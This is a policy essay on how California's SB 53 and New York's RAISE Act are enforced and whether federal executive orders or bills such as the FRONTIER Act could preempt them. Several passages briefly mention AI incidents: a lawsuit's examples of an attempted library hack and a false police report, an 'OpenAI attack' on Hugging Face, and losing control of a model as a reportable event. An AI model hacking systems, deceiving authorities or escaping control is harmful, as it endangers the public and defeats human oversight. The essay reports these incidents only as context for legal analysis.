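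Four nonprofit groups want something similar from the whole industry. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which took over xAI in 2026). Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on the same statute as Bonta's suit. Its examples from outside California include an attempt to hack a University of New Mexico library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private groups can seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, but only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines.

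### Enforcement in New York and the exchange of reports

ASSET, the enforcement unit that New York's attorney general announced in November, will enforce state AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) says the unit will also deal with digital scams, threats to privacy and, from June 2027, new protections for children who use chatbots. Frontier developers will be one part of its work, and probably a small part by number of cases.

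The offices that receive developers' reports could also treat them differently. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither law specifies how officials should analyse an incident report or a summary of internal risks. California's emergency office might file away a report that would lead DIGIT to ask further questions. A developer would then have more reason to satisfy New York, even where the statutes use identical words.

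Narayan's proposed channel for sharing confidential reports between states would reduce one source of difference. Officials in California and New York could compare what a company had told each of them, and states without a frontier AI law might learn of incidents they cannot require developers to report. Those states would still have to rely on California or New York to act on the information.

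## Whether the federal government can override the two laws

Congress can override SB 53 and the RAISE Act by statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The president cannot override them by order, so the Trump administration has turned mainly to the threat of lawsuits and conditions on federal money. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that differ widely in how they would treat the two laws.

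### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. Lawyers call this preemption and distinguish three forms:

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject.
- Conflict preemption: a state law gives way because nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or because it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.
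- Field preemption: Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room. The Supreme Court found this for the registration of foreign nationals in *Arizona v. United States* (2012).

Conflict and field preemption both require existing federal rules. Congress has enacted none on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the dispute is mostly about whether Congress should expressly ban state rules.

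A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may set a higher one. If Congress required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but would have to give it up if the rule were a ceiling.

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that an executive order announces policy and instructs federal officials, but generally cannot preempt state law. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only where Congress has given it authority over the subject.

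### Challenges under the Constitution

Courts can also strike down a state law when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer that states may not unduly burden that trade. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, which mostly affected farms in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' argument that a law with such large effects elsewhere was almost automatically invalid. As Bullock reads the majority opinion, a state law generally survives unless it purposely favours the state's own businesses over outsiders. A developer that writes a single safety framework for the whole country because California requires one is in much the same position as an Iowa farmer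 who rebuilds a barn for Californian customers. The nationwide influence that Hochul claimed for New York's law is therefore not enough to make it unconstitutional.

Opponents of state AI laws prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a court to strike down even an impartial law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used this test against proposals such as the RAISE Act, arguing that they were unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgement, which courts usually leave to legislatures. *Pike* concerned a rule about packing cantaloupes in Arizona, and the Court noted that it was not dealing with safety legislation.

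New York's territorial limit may give it a modest advantage here. The *Ross* majority did not protect laws that directly regulate dealings with no connection to the state. The RAISE Act covers only models with some link to New York, so the state can use the Act's text to answer that objection. SB 53 has no such clause, but California's courts presume that the legislature did not mean its statutes to apply outside the state.

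New York's exemption for its own universities may be open to legal challenge, since a court might see it as favouring in-state institutions. But the exemption covers academic research, and universities hardly compete with large frontier developers. Even a successful challenge might remove only the exemption.

The free-speech objection seems more serious to me, because both laws work by making companies publish things. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that parts of a state law probably violated the First Amendment. The law required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to take public positions on disputed risks. California would answer that a framework describes a company's own safety practices, which makes it closer to an ordinary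 product disclosure. New York is in a different federal circuit, so a ruling against one state's law would not automatically bind the other, and one law could be struck down while the other survives even though the texts match.

### The order of 11 December 2025

President Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs several agencies to act against state laws in the meantime.

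| Agency | Task | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | 90 days |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter models' truthful outputs | 90 days |
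| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list |

The FTC's task has little bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither law requires a model to change its answers. The FCC's task is directly relevant, because a federal disclosure standard would address the same subject as the two laws, but it is also the legally weakest part of the order. Bullock points out that the Communications Act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, which AI is not, and that the FCC had never claimed significant authority over AI development. Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

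A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name and mocked the idea that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The signed order names only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thought the change lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable", and he expected the administration to treat the RAISE Act similarly. But the signed order still requires Commerce to list laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and an official hostile to the two laws could describe them that way.

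On 19 February 2026, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked the Commerce Secretary to include the RAISE Act and Colorado's law on the list. *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (Office of Congressman Gabe Evans, 2026) does not mention SB 53, although New York had already agreed to rewrite its law to resemble California's. The most likely reason is that each man was complaining about his own state's law.

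### What the order has produced

The Justice Department set up its task force in a memo dated 9 January, S&P Global Market Intelligence reports. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the agencies had neither completed nor announced the Commerce list, the broadband conditions or the FTC's statement, all of which were due on 11 March.

AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* contradicts Axios, saying that Commerce published the list on 11 March and named SB 53 on it. Axios is the better source because it reported six weeks after that date, had put questions to the agencies, and quoted an FTC spokesman saying the FTC's own statement was still to come. The wiki's date therefore looks wrong, and its claim about SB 53 deserves no weight without a Commerce document to support it. The Axios report doesn't show whether Commerce published a list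 after April.

In December 2025, Bullock knew of no suit against the most notable state AI laws. He took this as a sign that the task force would find little to attack, because companies with a good preemption argument could already have sued. A suit could still have been filed in 2026. New York's duties do not begin until January, so companies have also had less reason to challenge the RAISE Act than SB 53.

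The threat to broadband funding may matter more than the lawsuits. Congress gave the broadband program $42.45 billion, and the order threatens the part that will not go to building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that this part exceeds $21 billion. States could argue that Congress never allowed Commerce to withhold these funds over AI policy. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt to tie transport grants to immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes Commerce's decisions unusually hard to overturn, and even a delay of a few years would hurt a state with a small budget.

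California and New York can afford to lose the money, as two conservative commentators quoted by Bullock conceded, but poorer states may be more cautious. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by mid-year and suggested that federal pressure might have kept the number down. The order could therefore leave both laws untouched and still slow their spread to other states, and the claim of a "national standard" partly depends on that spread.

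### Bills that would replace the state laws

Congress has already rejected a ban on state AI laws that would not have replaced them with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The 2026 proposals all include federal safety duties, but they differ on what would happen to the duties that states impose.

| Proposal | Date | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
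| --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | June 2026 | Federal duties replace them; three-year bar on state laws about model development |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | States could no longer enforce most of their duties; no expiry date |
| Senate draft | Reported in September 2026 | Federal law overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | November and December 2026 | States may keep or adopt stricter rules, according to its sponsors |

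Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, making their transparency, audit and whistleblower rules national. State attorneys general could enforce the federal version and request the confidential reports. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could preempt all three state laws. A critic in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected that the draft would replace the states' minimum requirements with a federal maximum.

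The bar on state laws would expire after three years, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* notes that the federal transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time. If Congress failed to renew them, companies would again be subject to whatever state laws remained.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same structure and the same figures. Several of its duties are stricter:

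- Large developers would need an annual independent audit.
- Losing control of a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, and so would unauthorized access to its weights. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.
- The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying.

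The bill also defines a "large" developer differently, as a company that had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development during the previous three years. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would have to publish a framework under the bill but not under either state's law. A company with $5 billion in revenue that had spent only $300 million on AI would have to publish one under both state laws but not under the bill. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the three years would also have to undergo assessment by federally licensed outside organizations.

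Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This would affect the two state laws unevenly.

| State rule | Could the state still enforce it? |
| --- | --- |
| Frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk | No |
| Incident reports | No |
| New York's registration | Probably not, since section 9 mentions registration tied to developing or releasing a model |
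| California's whistleblower protections | Probably, since they are not among the three subjects |
| General laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law | Yes |

The word "new" makes this less certain, because California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. But under section 9, states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws, and a ban on enforcement would have little purpose if every existing law were exempt.

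Section 9 also has an odd gap. It covers state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but does not clearly cover a rule requiring an AI "kill switch", as Hochul has suggested. The bill would therefore override the light rules that states have enacted without expressly forbidding some heavier ones they have only discussed. A developer could still argue that a kill-switch rule conflicted with the Commerce Secretary's new emergency powers.

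If the FRONTIER Act passed, much of SB 53's content would become a national standard under federal law. Hochul could fairly say that the states had led the way, but the RAISE Act would lose most of its force.

The OpenAI attack added pressure for faster action. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the act, wanted a committee to take it up in September with new language on containing models. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

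### A federal floor, and how the states could accept it

In November the House proposals began to change direction. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier labs. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state and others to set their own safeguards. The three released a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

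Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on the same day as the SAFE AI outline, with the full text to follow. The final wording that she and Obernolte propose for section 9 may therefore differ from the July version.

Under a floor, companies would have federal duties in addition to state ones. Both states' laws offer a way to reduce this duplication. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard can then satisfy California's reporting rule by complying with that standard. New York's law gives DIGIT a matching power.

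These clauses cover only incident reporting, so a developer using them would still have to meet all of each state's other requirements. The two offices could also disagree about the same federal rule. A 15-day federal deadline would match California's, but DIGIT could hardly call it equivalent to New York's 72 hours.

### What the new Congress changes

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress does not pass in the next few weeks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, two days before the bills lapse.

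The change makes a broad override of state laws less likely, because Democrats will run the committees and decide what reaches a vote. A federal floor would still not be easy to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. His December 2025 order says that a federal framework "must forbid" state laws that conflict with the order's policy. Democrats also disagree about how much to limit the states. Trahan, Subramanyam and Scott Peters sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes such limits, while Jacobs and Beyer want states to be free to go further. A stalemate is quite possible and would leave both state laws in force.

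### One federal rule or action by the states

The best argument for a single federal rule is that a company trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting terms for people who never voted for its legislators. This argument applies regardless of how many state laws exist today. Lawfare distinguishes rules about using AI from rules about building it. States can experiment freely with rules such as a school district's policy on when teachers may use AI, because that policy affects only the district, whereas rules about how labs develop models affect everyone. The federal government could also bring more expertise. The June draft would have given the federal testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now.

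The complaint about costs is weaker for these two laws. The concern in the December order is about start-ups facing 50 sets of rules, but the heaviest duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall only on companies with large revenues, and the states have largely converged so far. The audits that Illinois added and New York lawmakers now propose are a better example of the differing rules the industry fears. Peters, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork".

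The states reply that Congress has had years to act and has passed nothing. Without SB 53, developers would have had no legal duty of this kind to publish and follow a safety framework in 2026. State laws have also served as drafts for Congress, and the FRONTIER Act borrows definitions from them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged senators to set a strong minimum standard and not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

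I find the states' case convincing as long as the alternative is no federal rule. It is less clear-cut when the alternative is the FRONTIER Act, whose reporting duties are broader than either state's. My objection to that bill is that it would be hard to correct. Commerce could raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If cheaper training methods produced dangerous models below the thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law, and states could not fill the gap with their own disclosure rules. LawAI reached a similar view of the June draft. It opposed the draft as written but favoured a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

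### Federal access before release

The federal government already has some influence over frontier models without a statute. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An executive order on AI security also called for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the order came shortly before the June draft.

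This is a rival de facto standard. It applies to the model itself, whereas the state laws mostly apply to documents about it, and a company's participation covers all its customers in the country. But no law requires developers to take part, and the public has no equivalent of a published framework for checking the company's promises.
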